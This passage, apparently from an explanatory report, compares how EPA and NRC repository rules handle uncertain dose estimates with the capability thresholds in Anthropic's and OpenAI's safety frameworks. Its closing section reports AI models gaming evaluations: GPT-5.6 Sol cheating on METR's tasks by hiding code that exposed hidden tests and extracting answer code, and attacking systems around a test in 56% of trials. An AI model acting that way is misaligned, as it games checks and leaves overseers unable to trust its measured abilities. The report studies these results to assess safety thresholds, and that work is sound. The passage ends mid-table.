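If EPA insisted on a statistical test, the institute wanted it to use the 95th or 99th percentile. With the spread in DOE's results, a limit of 350 mrem on the 95th percentile would have allowed a mean of about 92 mrem, slightly stricter than the 100 mrem limit on the mean that EPA adopted. Like the median, though, a percentile doesn't reflect how large the doses above it are. In the example where 4% of runs give 100 mrem, the repository would pass a 95th percentile limit of 0.02 mrem.

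One anonymous commenter argued that the median would quietly remove rare events from the assessment. For an event to affect the median, the commenter reasoned, it has to happen in at least half the runs. Over a million years that requires a rate of about 7 in 10 million per year:

$$1 - e^{-\lambda \times 10^6} = 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda \approx 6.9 \times 10^{-7}$$

This is about 70 times the rate below which EPA let DOE leave events out, 1 in 100 million per year. EPA replied that an event at that cutoff would appear in only a few of 300 runs whatever statistic the rule used. That is true, but those few runs count towards the mean and barely affect the median. The commenter's arithmetic applies to runs in which an event either happens or doesn't. In DOE's 2008 assessment, each run averaged over chance events, so a rare eruption would have added a small, probability-weighted dose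 to all 300 runs and shifted the median too.

### What the supporters got right

DOE told EPA that the arithmetic mean distorts results spread over five to ten orders of magnitude. In its example of two equally likely runs, one at 1,000 mrem and one at 0.001 mrem, the higher run has nearly a million times as much influence on the mean. DOE considered the geometric mean the correct centre of such a distribution and thought analysts could handle results of zero, but it accepted the median as a reasonable substitute.

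The arithmetic is correct, but under EPA's model a dose a million times higher also does a million times as much harm, so it would be stranger for a health standard to give every dose equal influence. DOE, unlike Nevada, wanted a number that describes how the repository will probably behave, and the median is better for that purpose. The Nuclear Energy Institute agreed with DOE and added that DOE's past assessments had often put the mean near the 95th percentile. That matches EPA's evidence from disrupted periods but not the ratio of about three at the late peak.

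DOE had a better argument about the tails. Extreme results come from runs in which many inputs take values from the tails of their distributions, which are usually the parts analysts know least about. The median doesn't depend on these results, so it is a more reliable estimate than a mean that does. For 300 independent runs from a lognormal distribution, sampling theory gives these typical sampling errors:

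| Mean ÷ median | Typical error in the mean | Typical error in the median |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 11% |
| 9 | 52% | 15% |
| 50 | 290% | 20% |

At the spread opponents read from DOE's graphs, the mean is only slightly less reliable than the median. At a spread of four orders of magnitude, 300 runs cannot estimate the mean, and most sets of 300 would give too low a value because they would miss the rare, huge doses. DOE's objection would then be serious, although switching to the median would only hide those doses. More runs, or sampling aimed at the dangerous combinations of inputs, would reduce the sampling error, but they would not show whether the analysts had the tails of the input distributions right.

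### Did the choice decide the outcome?

Nevada accused EPA of choosing the median because the site's median dose could meet the limit. The state estimated that the median peak dose was around 300 mrem, just under the proposed limit of 350, and that about 42% of the runs exceeded the limit. Another opponent, the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, read DOE's 2000 assessment as showing a mean of about 600 mrem and a median of about 200.

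The table applies each test to three of DOE's assessments. The medians are rough. Those for 2000 come from the opponents' readings, those for 2002 from the institute's estimate that the median was a third or a quarter of the mean, and those for 2008 from the lognormal estimate based on DOE's percentiles.

| DOE assessment | Highest mean (mrem) | Median (mrem) | 350 on the median (2005) | 350 on the mean | 100 on the median | 100 on the mean (2008) |
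|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 490 | 200–300 | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 2002 | 150 | 40–50 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 2008 | 2.0 | 0.9 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Nevada was right about the 2000 assessment, which would have failed on the mean but passed on the median. But by 2005 DOE had published the 2002 figures, which would have met a 350 mrem limit on either statistic. That weakens the charge that the site needed the median to pass. Under the final limit of 100 mrem, the 2002 assessment would have passed on the median but failed on the mean.

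If the mean is three times the median, the 2008 rule is about ten times stricter than the proposal it replaced. Lowering the limit from 350 to 100 mrem accounts for a factor of 3.5, and switching from the median to the mean accounts for the remaining factor of three.

### The sentence on page 123

The 2004 ruling was based on the clause of the Energy Policy Act of 1992 that ties EPA's standard to the Academy's findings and recommendations. EPA's 2005 proposal therefore had to explain how the median was consistent with the Academy's 1995 report. The agency said the Academy "did not speak explicitly to any particular performance measure" and had left the decision to EPA.

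The Academy advised on page 123 of its report that "the mean values of calculations be the basis for comparison" with its recommended standards. Nevada, the Natural Resources Defense Council and others pointed this out. EPA quoted the sentence in its 2008 final rule and named comments about it as the main reason for its decision to adopt the mean.

Even without page 123, the 2005 claim was weak. EPA acknowledged that the Academy used the phrase "expected value" when it defined risk, but said the Academy had not given the phrase a statistical meaning. In probability theory, the expected value is the mean, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities.

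DOE and the Nuclear Energy Institute argued for keeping the median. DOE observed that the Academy's sentence comes from a passage comparing its advice with the general standard, 40 CFR 191, which covers only 10,000 years, and that the report never discusses which statistic suits very lopsided results. DOE concluded that the sentence was a policy suggestion that could not bind EPA. The institute cited the Academy's statement that the acceptable level of risk is a question of public policy.

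DOE was right that the Academy gave little reasoning for the sentence. But the 1992 Act requires EPA's standards to be consistent with the Academy's recommendations, however well the Academy explained them, and the sentence begins "We recommend". The Academy expressly left the level of risk to policymakers, but that is a separate matter from the choice of statistic. EPA declined to adopt DOE's reading, citing the "express mandate" of the Act. After losing in court in 2004 for departing from the same report, EPA would have taken a considerable legal risk by departing from a plainer passage.

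EPA therefore never settled the technical argument. It wrote in 2008 that the points about the median and the geometric mean "do not require response" because it had adopted the mean on the Academy's recommendation. It did not withdraw its claim that a few extreme runs make the mean unrepresentative, or say whether Kocher and Thorne had persuaded it.

### Mean of the peaks and Nevada's lawsuit

EPA did answer one technical proposal, and its reply mostly settles which mean the rule limits. The commenter John Walton proposed averaging the highest dose from each run, whatever year it occurred. EPA refused and endorsed the peak of the year-by-year mean. It reasoned that an average of peaks from different years has no "time of peak risk", the phrase in the Academy's advice. It added that an average of peaks hundreds of thousands of years apart does not correctly represent the risk to any one person.

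EPA conceded that the mean of the peaks might seem preferable when many or all runs exceed the limit at some time but the mean curve stays below it. This is the extreme form of risk dilution. EPA relied on NRC to prevent it by checking that DOE had not made its input distributions unreasonably wide.

EPA was less convincing when it doubted that risk dilution would be worse under the median. When short peaks are scattered over a million years, the mean is low in every year, but the median is zero.

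Nevada also challenged the 2008 rule in court, but the lawsuit has not changed the standard, which EPA still listed in its 2008 form in March 2026. The rule already used the mean, as Nevada had asked, but its 100 mrem limit is more than six times the 15 mrem Nevada had wanted for the whole period.

The 1992 Act gives the Academy's advice this force only for Yucca Mountain. If the country picks a new site and EPA rewrites the general standard for it, EPA will not be bound by page 123 and could propose the median again with its 2005 arguments. It would then have to answer an objection it could leave unanswered in 2008, that only the mean measures the risk to the exposed person.

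## What happens to rare but severe outcomes?

The mean, which EPA adopted in 2008, weights a rare disaster by its probability, while the median would barely reflect it. But DOE may leave the rarest events out of the assessment. When a rare event is included, the mean multiplies its dose by its small probability, so a dose of hundreds of mrem can add only a fraction of a mrem. WIPP's rule limits releases at two probabilities but has no separate limit for the largest releases.

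### What DOE may leave out

A screening cutoff is the probability below which a rule lets analysts leave out an event. At Yucca Mountain it is 1 chance in 100 million per year, or about 0.01% over 10,000 years and 1% over a million years. EPA took it from the general standard, 40 CFR 191, so WIPP has the same cutoff, stated as one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years.

The cutoff suits WIPP's limits well. An omitted event can add at most 0.0001 to the probability of exceeding 10 units, a tenth of what the rule allows at that level, so a single omission can hardly change whether the repository complies. Ten such events could use up the whole allowance, so analysts mustn't split one hazard into many small ones. Yucca Mountain's test averages doses, and a dose can be very large, so there is no similar limit on how much an omitted event might have added to the average.

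When EPA extended the Yucca Mountain period from 10,000 years to a million, some commenters wanted the probability cutoff for omitting events lowered by the same factor of 100, to 1 in 10 billion per year. That would have kept the chance of an omitted event occurring within the period at 0.01%. Others argued that no cutoff was needed because the assessment already multiplies each event's dose by its probability, so including a very unlikely event could do no harm. They quoted the Academy's statement that "all these scenarios need to be quantified".

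EPA answered that nobody could estimate such low probabilities. The Earth is about 4.6 billion years old, so an event with a yearly chance of 1 in 10 billion may never have happened anywhere. The rocks at Yucca Mountain are only 10 to 12 million years old and could hold no trace of most events that rare. EPA also cited the Academy, which did not want "highly improbable events" to rule out a well-designed repository. In discussing volcanoes, the Academy had suggested that a yearly probability of 1 in 100 million "might be sufficiently low to constitute a negligible risk". EPA applied this tentative suggestion to every other kind of event.

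The geological argument against a cutoff of 1 in 10 billion per year is good, but it also weakens the case for the cutoff EPA kept, 1 in 100 million. An event that has not happened in 10 million years could still have a yearly probability as high as 3 in 10 million, 30 times EPA's cutoff, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no event in 10 million years. The geological record therefore can't show by itself that an event falls below the cutoff, and analysts also have to argue why the event should be rarer than its absence suggests.

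EPA left out of its assessment any repeat of the enormous eruptions that built Yucca Mountain 12 to 14 million years ago and left rock more than 1,800 metres thick. A naive estimate based on one episode in that time gives a rate of about 8 in 100 million per year, which is above the cutoff. EPA reasoned that volcanism of that type had ended and that only the much smaller basaltic kind was likely to recur. It added that an eruption on the old scale would change the geology so completely that the assessment would be meaningless. Both points are reasonable, but they are judgments about geology, and EPA described the cutoff as a "policy judgment".

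EPA also denied that combinations of rare events would open the assessment to speculation. Two independent events that each have a one-in-a-million chance per year have a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening in the same year, because their probabilities multiply. But the chance that both happen at some point in a million years is about 40%, and the second may hit containers that the first has already weakened. A model has to track accumulated damage to capture this.

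DOE may drop a more likely event too, if leaving it out would not significantly change the results for the first 10,000 years. With few exceptions, the event can then stay out of the analysis for the whole million years. The exceptions include general corrosion of the containers, which EPA named because slow corrosion could seem insignificant early on but dominate later. In response to the Nuclear Energy Institute, NRC confirmed that DOE could leave out criticality (a nuclear chain reaction in the buried waste) and corrosion by microbes for the whole period if it could justify omitting them for the first 10,000 years. DOE told EPA that it had rechecked the events it had dropped as insignificant and that none mattered later. EPA considered letting NRC add other events to the later analysis but decided that the search for them would become too speculative.

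### A higher cutoff for groundwater and drilling

Besides the main dose limits, Yucca Mountain has a groundwater standard and a test of what happens if someone drills into the repository. EPA told NRC to leave "unlikely" events out of both, because these tests concern how the repository would normally behave, but it did not define "unlikely." In the Federal Register (2002), NRC defined unlikely events as those with a probability below 1 in 100,000 per year, or a 10% chance over 10,000 years, and stated that this definition set no precedent for other uses of the word.

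EPA had asked for 1 in a million per year, arguing that this was the middle of the range between events almost certain to happen within 10,000 years (1 in 10,000 per year) and those below the screening cutoff. NRC replied that it was the middle only on a logarithmic scale, and that an event with a 1% chance of happening in that time was not likely in any ordinary sense. Nevada wanted no extra exclusion. DOE, the Nuclear Energy Institute and the utility Exelon supported NRC's figure.

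NRC's definition of "unlikely" made sense for a 10,000-year test, but the drilling test now covers a million years and uses the same yearly cutoff. An event with one chance in 200,000 per year would probably happen about five times in that period, and the test would still exclude it as unlikely.

Nevada's main objection was that the exclusion removed volcanoes, which might be the largest source of risk. NRC answered that EPA had told it to sort events by likelihood, not risk. NRC also expected the omission to make little difference, because most of the dose from an eruption would arrive through the air and these two tests concern water. This second answer now looks weak, because molten rock can also enter the tunnels without reaching the surface and break the containers, leaving the waste for groundwater to carry away. By 2008 such intrusions were one of the main sources of the calculated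 dose. Volcanoes still count towards the 15 mrem limit for individuals, as NRC (2002) stressed when it announced the change.

### How much a weighted event adds

Suppose that an event has a yearly probability λ and, if it happens, gives a dose of D mrem a year for T years. In any given year the chance that the event occurred within the last T years is about λT, so it adds roughly

$$\lambda \times T \times D$$

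to the mean dose. An event at the cutoff that gives 10,000 mrem a year for 1,000 years adds 0.1 mrem. If each run either contains the event or doesn't, the median does not move at all.

| Yearly probability | How long the dose lasts (years) | Dose if it happens (mrem a year) | Added to the mean (mrem a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 million | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
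| 1 in 100 million | Never fades | 10,000 | 100 after 1 million years |
| 1 in 10 billion | Never fades | 10,000 | 1 after 1 million years |

The event in the third row uses up the whole limit for the later period. If the dose fades, an event adds the same amount to the mean dose however long the assessment runs. If the dose never fades, the event adds more as the assessment gets longer, because the chance that it has already happened keeps growing. The commenters who wanted a lower cutoff were therefore right about lasting damage, because an omitted event can add up to 100 times as much to the mean dose when the period is 100 times longer. For damage that heals within a few thousand years, EPA's unchanged cutoff leaves out very little of the mean dose.

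Weighting doses by probability also lets the rule accept extreme doses. An event at the cutoff whose effects lasted 1,000 years could give people 10 million mrem a year, many times a lethal dose, and add only 100 mrem to the mean. This is defensible in terms of individual risk, because someone living near the site would have about one chance in 100,000 of living during the affected period, while a lifetime at 100 mrem a year carries a fatal cancer risk of about 4 in 1,000 under EPA's conversion. But if the event happened, it would kill everyone who lived there. The mean is the same whether the harm falls on one generation or is spread over thousands of years.

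### The volcano at Yucca Mountain

A small volcano, Lathrop Wells, erupted about 80,000 years ago some 20 kilometres south of the site, according to Hinze, Marsh and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating Igneous Activity at Yucca Mountain*, a report from NRC's advisory committee on nuclear waste. DOE considers two kinds of volcanic event at the repository. In an eruption, molten rock carries waste to the surface and scatters it as ash. In an intrusion, the molten rock stays underground and damages the containers. DOE may limit the analysis to events that cut directly through the repository.

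DOE's volcanic hazard study from the mid-1990s, adjusted for the layout planned in 2000, put the average chance of such an event at 1.6 in 100 million per year. That is barely above the cutoff, and amounts to a chance of about 0.016% in 10,000 years and 1.6% in a million. Under NRC's rule, as published by FindLaw, the cutoff applies even to the volcanic analysis that EPA specifically requires, so DOE could have left volcanoes out if its estimate had been 40% lower.

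Others have argued for a much higher figure. *Reduced Likelihood of Volcanic Disruption of a Geologic Repository at Yucca Mountain* (Coleman and Marsh, 2007) used the region's past eruptions to dispute claims that molten rock could penetrate the repository at a rate of 1 in a million per year, about 60 times DOE's average. Published estimates therefore vary widely, and the lowest are close to the point where the scenario would be dropped from the assessment.

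To calculate the dose from intrusions, DOE simulated one at each of ten dates, estimated the doses for the dates in between, and weighted them all by the yearly probability:

$$\bar{D}(\tau) = \int_0^{\tau} \lambda\, D(\tau \mid t)\, dt$$

Here $D(\tau \mid t)$ is the conditional dose, meaning the dose in year τ if an intrusion occurs in year t. DOE's *Total System Performance Assessment Model/Analysis for the License Application* (2008) works through one of the 300 realizations in detail. In that realization, the expected annual dose from intrusions at 10,000 years is about 0.054 mrem, less than half a percent of the 15 mrem limit. The actual dose in the same year has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding 184 mrem, about 12 times the limit.

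If this realization used an intrusion rate near DOE's average, the chance of an intrusion within 10,000 years was about 1.6 in 10,000. Dividing the expected dose of 0.054 mrem a year by that chance gives an average dose after an intrusion of roughly 340 mrem a year. By 500,000 years, the realization's expected dose from intrusions had grown about sixfold, to 0.31 mrem a year. That is much less than the 50-fold increase in the period, so the dose from an intrusion persists but declines somewhat.

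Volcanic activity accounted for a large share of a small total dose. In 2002 Nevada described it as the largest contributor to risk in DOE's assessment of the time, and NRC did not dispute this. By 2008 intrusions and earthquakes were jointly the largest contributors, and the highest mean dose from all causes was only 2.0 mrem. With a volcanic rate 60 times higher, the dose in the example would still be only about 3 mrem at 10,000 years. The repository would therefore meet the mean-dose limit under any published estimate of the rate, unless DOE has badly underestimated the dose from a volcanic event.

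### Beyond ten times the limit at WIPP

WIPP's rule has no third limit beyond 10 units, so it treats a release of 100 units like one of 11 if both are less likely than one in 1,000. The standard therefore loosens again in the tail, where the size of a release multiplied by the allowed probability of exceeding it rises from 0.01 at 10 units to 0.1 at 100 units.

| Release (EPA units) | Allowed probability of exceeding it | Product |
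|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 |

The rule is ten times stricter at 10 units than equal expected harm would require, no stricter at 100 units, and ten times looser at 1,000 units. In a repository of the size that EPA modelled in 1985, 1 unit corresponded to 1,000 deaths, so a release of 100 units would mean 100,000 deaths.

A release can't exceed what is buried, but that limit is high, since 100 units of plutonium-239 would be only 1% of the buried transuranic radioactivity. WIPP's results are far below 100 units. In the worst case that EPA calculated for the 2019 application, the release with one chance in 1,000 of being exceeded was under 2 units. The gap in the standard matters more for a future repository that has to meet it, especially one in rock where a single event could breach many containers.

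A third limit would not have been easy to write. If EPA had continued the pattern of its first two limits, in which a tenfold larger release must be a hundred times rarer, the limit at 100 units would have been one chance in 100,000. That is a tenth of the screening cutoff, so an applicant could have left out the events the limit was meant to control. Checking compliance would also have needed far more computing, because at that probability most batches of 10,000 futures would contain no release that large.

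### One borehole, with no probability attached

WIPP's assessment samples random drilling histories, but EPA's rule for Yucca Mountain prescribes a single drilling event. A driller bores through one waste container and down to the water table, leaving a direct path for water to carry waste into the aquifer. The drilling happens at the earliest date a driller could pierce a container without noticing, which depends on how long DOE expects the metal to last. The resulting dose must meet the same two limits as in the main test.

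Analysts do not estimate how often people would drill into the repository, because the Academy saw no scientific basis for predicting it. The Academy added that better surface surveys of rock might make exploratory drilling rarer. Nevada wanted the test to include several boreholes. NRC refused, reasoning that the test measures the repository's resilience and that estimating the number of boreholes would add speculation but little information about that resilience.

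Nevada had a point that one hole is a mild test. But this is also the strictest treatment of a disruptive event in either rule, because DOE has to assume that the drilling happens and count the dose in full. If NRC judged a volcanic intrusion the same way, the realization described above would give about 340 mrem at 10,000 years, more than 20 times the limit of 15 mrem. Instead it contributes 0.054 mrem. NRC treats the two events differently only because geologists were willing to estimate a probability for volcanic intrusion and nobody would do so for drilling.

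### Should regulators see the conditional dose?

*Modeling Igneous Disruption in Yucca Mountain Total System Performance Assessment* (Swift, Sauer and colleagues) reports the volcanic results of DOE's 2000 assessment as a probability-weighted dose, because NRC had specified that measure. A reader who sees only "0.054 mrem" can't tell whether that means a steady, trivial leak or a remote chance of several hundred mrem.

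Reporting both numbers would take almost no extra work. DOE had to calculate the conditional doses before it could weight them, and its 2008 model report includes a CCDF of the dose from intrusions at 10,000 years, much like WIPP's graph of releases. Reporting them separately would also distinguish the argument about how often intrusions happen from the argument about how large a dose they would cause. Volcanologists disagree about the rate by a factor of 60, but that doesn't affect the dose from an intrusion, which depends on how the containers and the waste behave. An engineer trying to make the repository safer would learn more from the conditional dose, as would anyone asking whether the repository is "resilient and safe in response to meaningful disruptions", which is what EPA aimed to find out in 2005.

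The usual worry is that people will misread the larger number, the conditional dose. This worry has some basis, since several opponents misread the 95th percentile in 2005. The conditional dose also depends on the condition chosen, so an analyst could make it look more alarming or more reassuring by choosing whether an intrusion happens ten years or 10,000 years after closure. Publishing the whole curve of dose against probability deals with most of these problems.

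Setting a legal limit on conditional doses would be harder to justify. Regulators would have to decide which events the limit covers, and the natural dividing line is the screening cutoff. Doses from an event with a probability of 1.6 in 100 million per year would then have to meet the full limit, while doses from an event at 0.9 in 100 million would have no limit. Whether Yucca Mountain complies could depend on a difference in the volcanic rate too small for geologists to measure. Under the mean, a small error in the rate changes the result only slightly, except at the cutoff.

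### Limits on the tail itself

A rule could also limit a high percentile of the results, or the average of the worst cases, such as the mean of the worst 1% of outcomes. As an example with invented doses, suppose that a site gives everyone 1 mrem a year unless a rare event has occurred, and that the chance that it has occurred is 1.6 in 10,000, as for the volcano at 10,000 years.

| Dose after the event (mrem a year) | Mean | 99th percentile | Average of the worst 1% |
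|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 2.6 | 1 | 161 |
| 100,000 | 17 | 1 | 1,601 |

The 99th percentile does not reflect the event, because the event is rarer than 1 in 100. The 99.99th percentile would be 10,000 or 100,000 mrem, but it would fall to 1 mrem if the event's probability were just below 1 in 10,000. WIPP's two limits also miss outcomes rarer than 1 in 1,000, because they effectively cap the 90th and 99.9th percentiles of the release.

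The average of the worst 1% of outcomes depends on both how severe a rare event is and how likely it is. It is calculated from the same information as the mean, and because doses can't be negative, it can't exceed 100 times the mean. A limit of 1,500 mrem on it would add nothing to a 15 mrem limit on the mean. Any lower limit would reject some repositories that pass today, and setting one would mean deciding how much worse a concentrated disaster is than the same harm spread out, which neither US rule does for doses.

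Regulators would also have to specify which set of outcomes the worst 1% comes from. In DOE's 2008 results, the 95th percentile of 8.3 mrem is taken across runs that each already average over chance events. A limit on that percentile, or on the average of the worst three runs in 300, would guard against the site being worse than analysts think. It would do little about a volcano, because every run has already multiplied the volcano's dose by a tiny probability. To capture the dose from an actual eruption, analysts would have to combine the chance events and the uncertain inputs into a single distribution of actual doses, as the mean CCDF does at WIPP.

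Such a distribution would still include only the events that passed the screening. Over the first 10,000 years, a limit on the worst 1 in 10,000 outcomes would apply at the same probability below which DOE may exclude events, so whether a repository met the limit would depend mainly on which events analysts had left out.

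## How do today's AI risk thresholds deal with uncertain estimates?

EPA and NRC limit a calculated release or dose, while AI developers mostly limit what a model can do. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and a model that reaches it triggers extra safeguards or a halt. A risk threshold would instead limit the probability and severity of harm, as WIPP's containment requirement does for releases. The thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI apply in late 2026 are capability thresholds, and neither company's policy specifies what probability of catastrophe would be too high.

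Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued for numerical limits on risk in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). For example, a limit might cap the increase, in percentage points, in the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage. They considered these risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on capability thresholds but do not publish numerical risk limits that would explain how they set those thresholds.

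### How wide would a numerical estimate be?

Deaths from AI-assisted attacks are hard to estimate. An analyst might, for example, multiply five quantities: the number of groups that would try, the number of attempts each would make per year, the chance that the model supplies what the group lacks, the chance that the attempt then succeeds, and the deaths per successful attempt. But most of these would have to come from expert judgment.

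Suppose that the experts know each quantity to within a factor of three either way, with 90% confidence, and that their errors are independent and lognormal. The errors partly cancel, so the product is uncertain by a factor of

$$3^{\sqrt{5}} \approx 12$$

either way. The mean is then about three times the median, close to the ratio that opponents read off DOE's graphs for Yucca Mountain's late peak. But the errors may not be independent. If the experts have misjudged all five quantities in the same direction, perhaps because they share a mistaken picture of how attackers work, the factor is 3⁵, or 243 either way, and the mean is about 260 times the median.

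A capability threshold avoids this multiplication because the developer only has to estimate what the model can do. But whoever chooses the threshold still has to make assumptions about the other four quantities, and usually doesn't write them down. If the number of groups planning attacks later doubles, the risk doubles but the threshold stays the same. EPA's dose limit at Yucca Mountain has the same weakness, since it didn't change when EPA raised its estimate of the cancer risk per millirem.

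### Anthropic's "strong argument"

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use non-novel weapons. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it instead of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. The other two thresholds cover sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research.

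Beyond each threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" about the remaining risk. For weapons, the argument must show that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing it. This wording limits a change in probability, so it has the form of a risk threshold but no number. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. The chance has doubled but risen by only a hundredth of a percentage point. A developer could call the increase significant or insignificant and stay within the wording.

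The policy also has no equivalent of WIPP's 95 percent confidence requirement. Its usual standard of proof is "strong". For automated research, Anthropic adds that analyses of threats from AI systems should meet "very high evidentiary standards", because AI systems might by then have produced, or tampered with, much of the evidence.

One threshold does contain some arithmetic. A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also does so if Anthropic observes or expects the pace of AI progress to double, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and the trend likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If normal progress multiplies the effective computing behind a model by 9 a year (3 from more hardware and 3 from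 better algorithms), then double the pace is a factor of 81. For any observed growth, the ratio of the new pace to the old is

$$\frac{\ln(\text{observed yearly growth})}{\ln(\text{normal yearly growth})}$$

If the observed growth is 40-fold and normal growth is 9-fold, the pace has risen by a factor of 1.7 and the model does not meet this part of the test. If normal growth was 6-fold, the factor is 2.06 and the model meets it. Normal growth has to be estimated from a period without significant AI contributions to research, and that period gets further in the past with each new model. Anthropic revised the definition in July and wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

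The words "observe or expect" seem to refer to a best estimate, so a pace that had probably risen by a factor of 1.7 but might have risen by 2.5 would stay below the threshold. The standard for the cause of the speed-up is much lower, because the developer need only find it plausible that automation is responsible. The threshold therefore treats uncertainty in two ways, and the more cautious plausibility test applies only after the best estimate of the speed-up is high enough.

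Until October 2024, Anthropic's method included a sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic dropped it because the science of evaluations could not yet support confident predictions about how large a buffer should be. A later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, allowed the company to deploy a model without stronger safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This replaced a numerical margin with a verbal one, much as NRC had wanted EPA to describe unlikely releases in words.

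Anthropic's current policy commits it to delay a highly capable model only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The present version commits it to a delay if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop such a model, or strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments. If the evidence about competitors is unclear, neither commitment applies, although Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

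Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, whereas for the repositories, DOE argues that the repository complies and another agency judges the argument. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately determine which developers' arguments are good enough, but it requires outside review only in certain cases, such as when a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report omits important information.

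### What does "cannot rule out" require?

OpenAI's wording is more cautious about uncertainty. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability as that which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as that which could open unprecedented ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a general instruction.

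On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. Although OpenAI had not confirmed that Astra had reached the level, the finding led it to pause internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls and to monitor the model's reasoning and actions during training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

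This is in effect a test on an upper bound. The developer acts if, given the evidence, the model might be capable enough to reach the threshold, even if the developer's best estimate is lower. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, describes the same practice. It treats the result of a one-time test as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling", since better tools and prompts may later improve the model's performance. Some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score on them does not prove that it has.

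OpenAI doesn't state how much confidence it needs before it can rule something out. The reasoning behind WIPP's 300 curves shows how much this matters. If a model fails every one of a series of independent attempts at a dangerous task, the highest success rate that the result leaves open at 95 percent confidence depends on the number of attempts:

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out |
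|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even after 299 failures, the result applies only to the tasks in the test and the way the testers prompted the model. A developer that ran 20 attempts and one that ran 299 could both report that the model never succeeded, but the second would have ruled out much lower success rates.

An upper-bound test penalises ignorance, as the commenter David Kocher wanted the Yucca Mountain standard to do. Fewer tests leave more possibilities open, so a developer that wants to avoid the restrictions has a reason to test more. However, a strict reading could put almost any capable model over the threshold, because nobody can rule out every ability. OpenAI makes the final decision through what its framework calls a "holistic judgment", which leaves it room to avoid that result but makes the outcome hard for outsiders to predict.

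### Uncertainty about the safeguards

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI moved from being unable to rule out that Astra met the Critical level to believing that it did. In tests led by experts, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack that escaped the browser's protections. It had also scored 100% on a public benchmark of exploit development. Because Astra might have seen that benchmark's answers in training, OpenAI built another from 20 more recent flaws, and during the test the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The August restrictions came about three and a half weeks before this conclusion. A rule that waited for a best estimate would have left Astra's development under looser controls for those weeks.

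But OpenAI then used a vaguer standard to decide whether it could release the model. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI judged that Astra's did. It reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not name a refusal rate that would have been too low. If each request were an independent attempt, a user who tried eight times would get through about half the time:

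$$1 - 0.915^8 \approx 0.51$$

The calculation shows why a refusal rate can't be compared with a risk limit until someone specifies how often attackers try and how often the defences besides the model's refusals fail. It doesn't estimate the chance of a successful attack, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also uses classifiers, account monitoring and access limits.

OpenAI also tested whether models would attack the systems around a test when the assigned task was too hard. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's post does not give the number of tests, and even zero attempts in 100 tests would be consistent with a true rate of 3%. The *Frontier Governance Framework* calls for "appropriate safety margins" when OpenAI decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but does not specify their size. OpenAI's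 rule for uncertainty about a model's capabilities is much clearer than its rule for uncertainty about whether the safeguards will work.

### One model, three measurements

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, provided a clear example of how an estimate can depend on an analyst's choice. In June 2026, it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

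The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case its intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways. The last two columns of the table below compare each result with two invented cutoffs, since no rule in force limits time horizons.

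| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Cutoff of 30 hours | Cutoff of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
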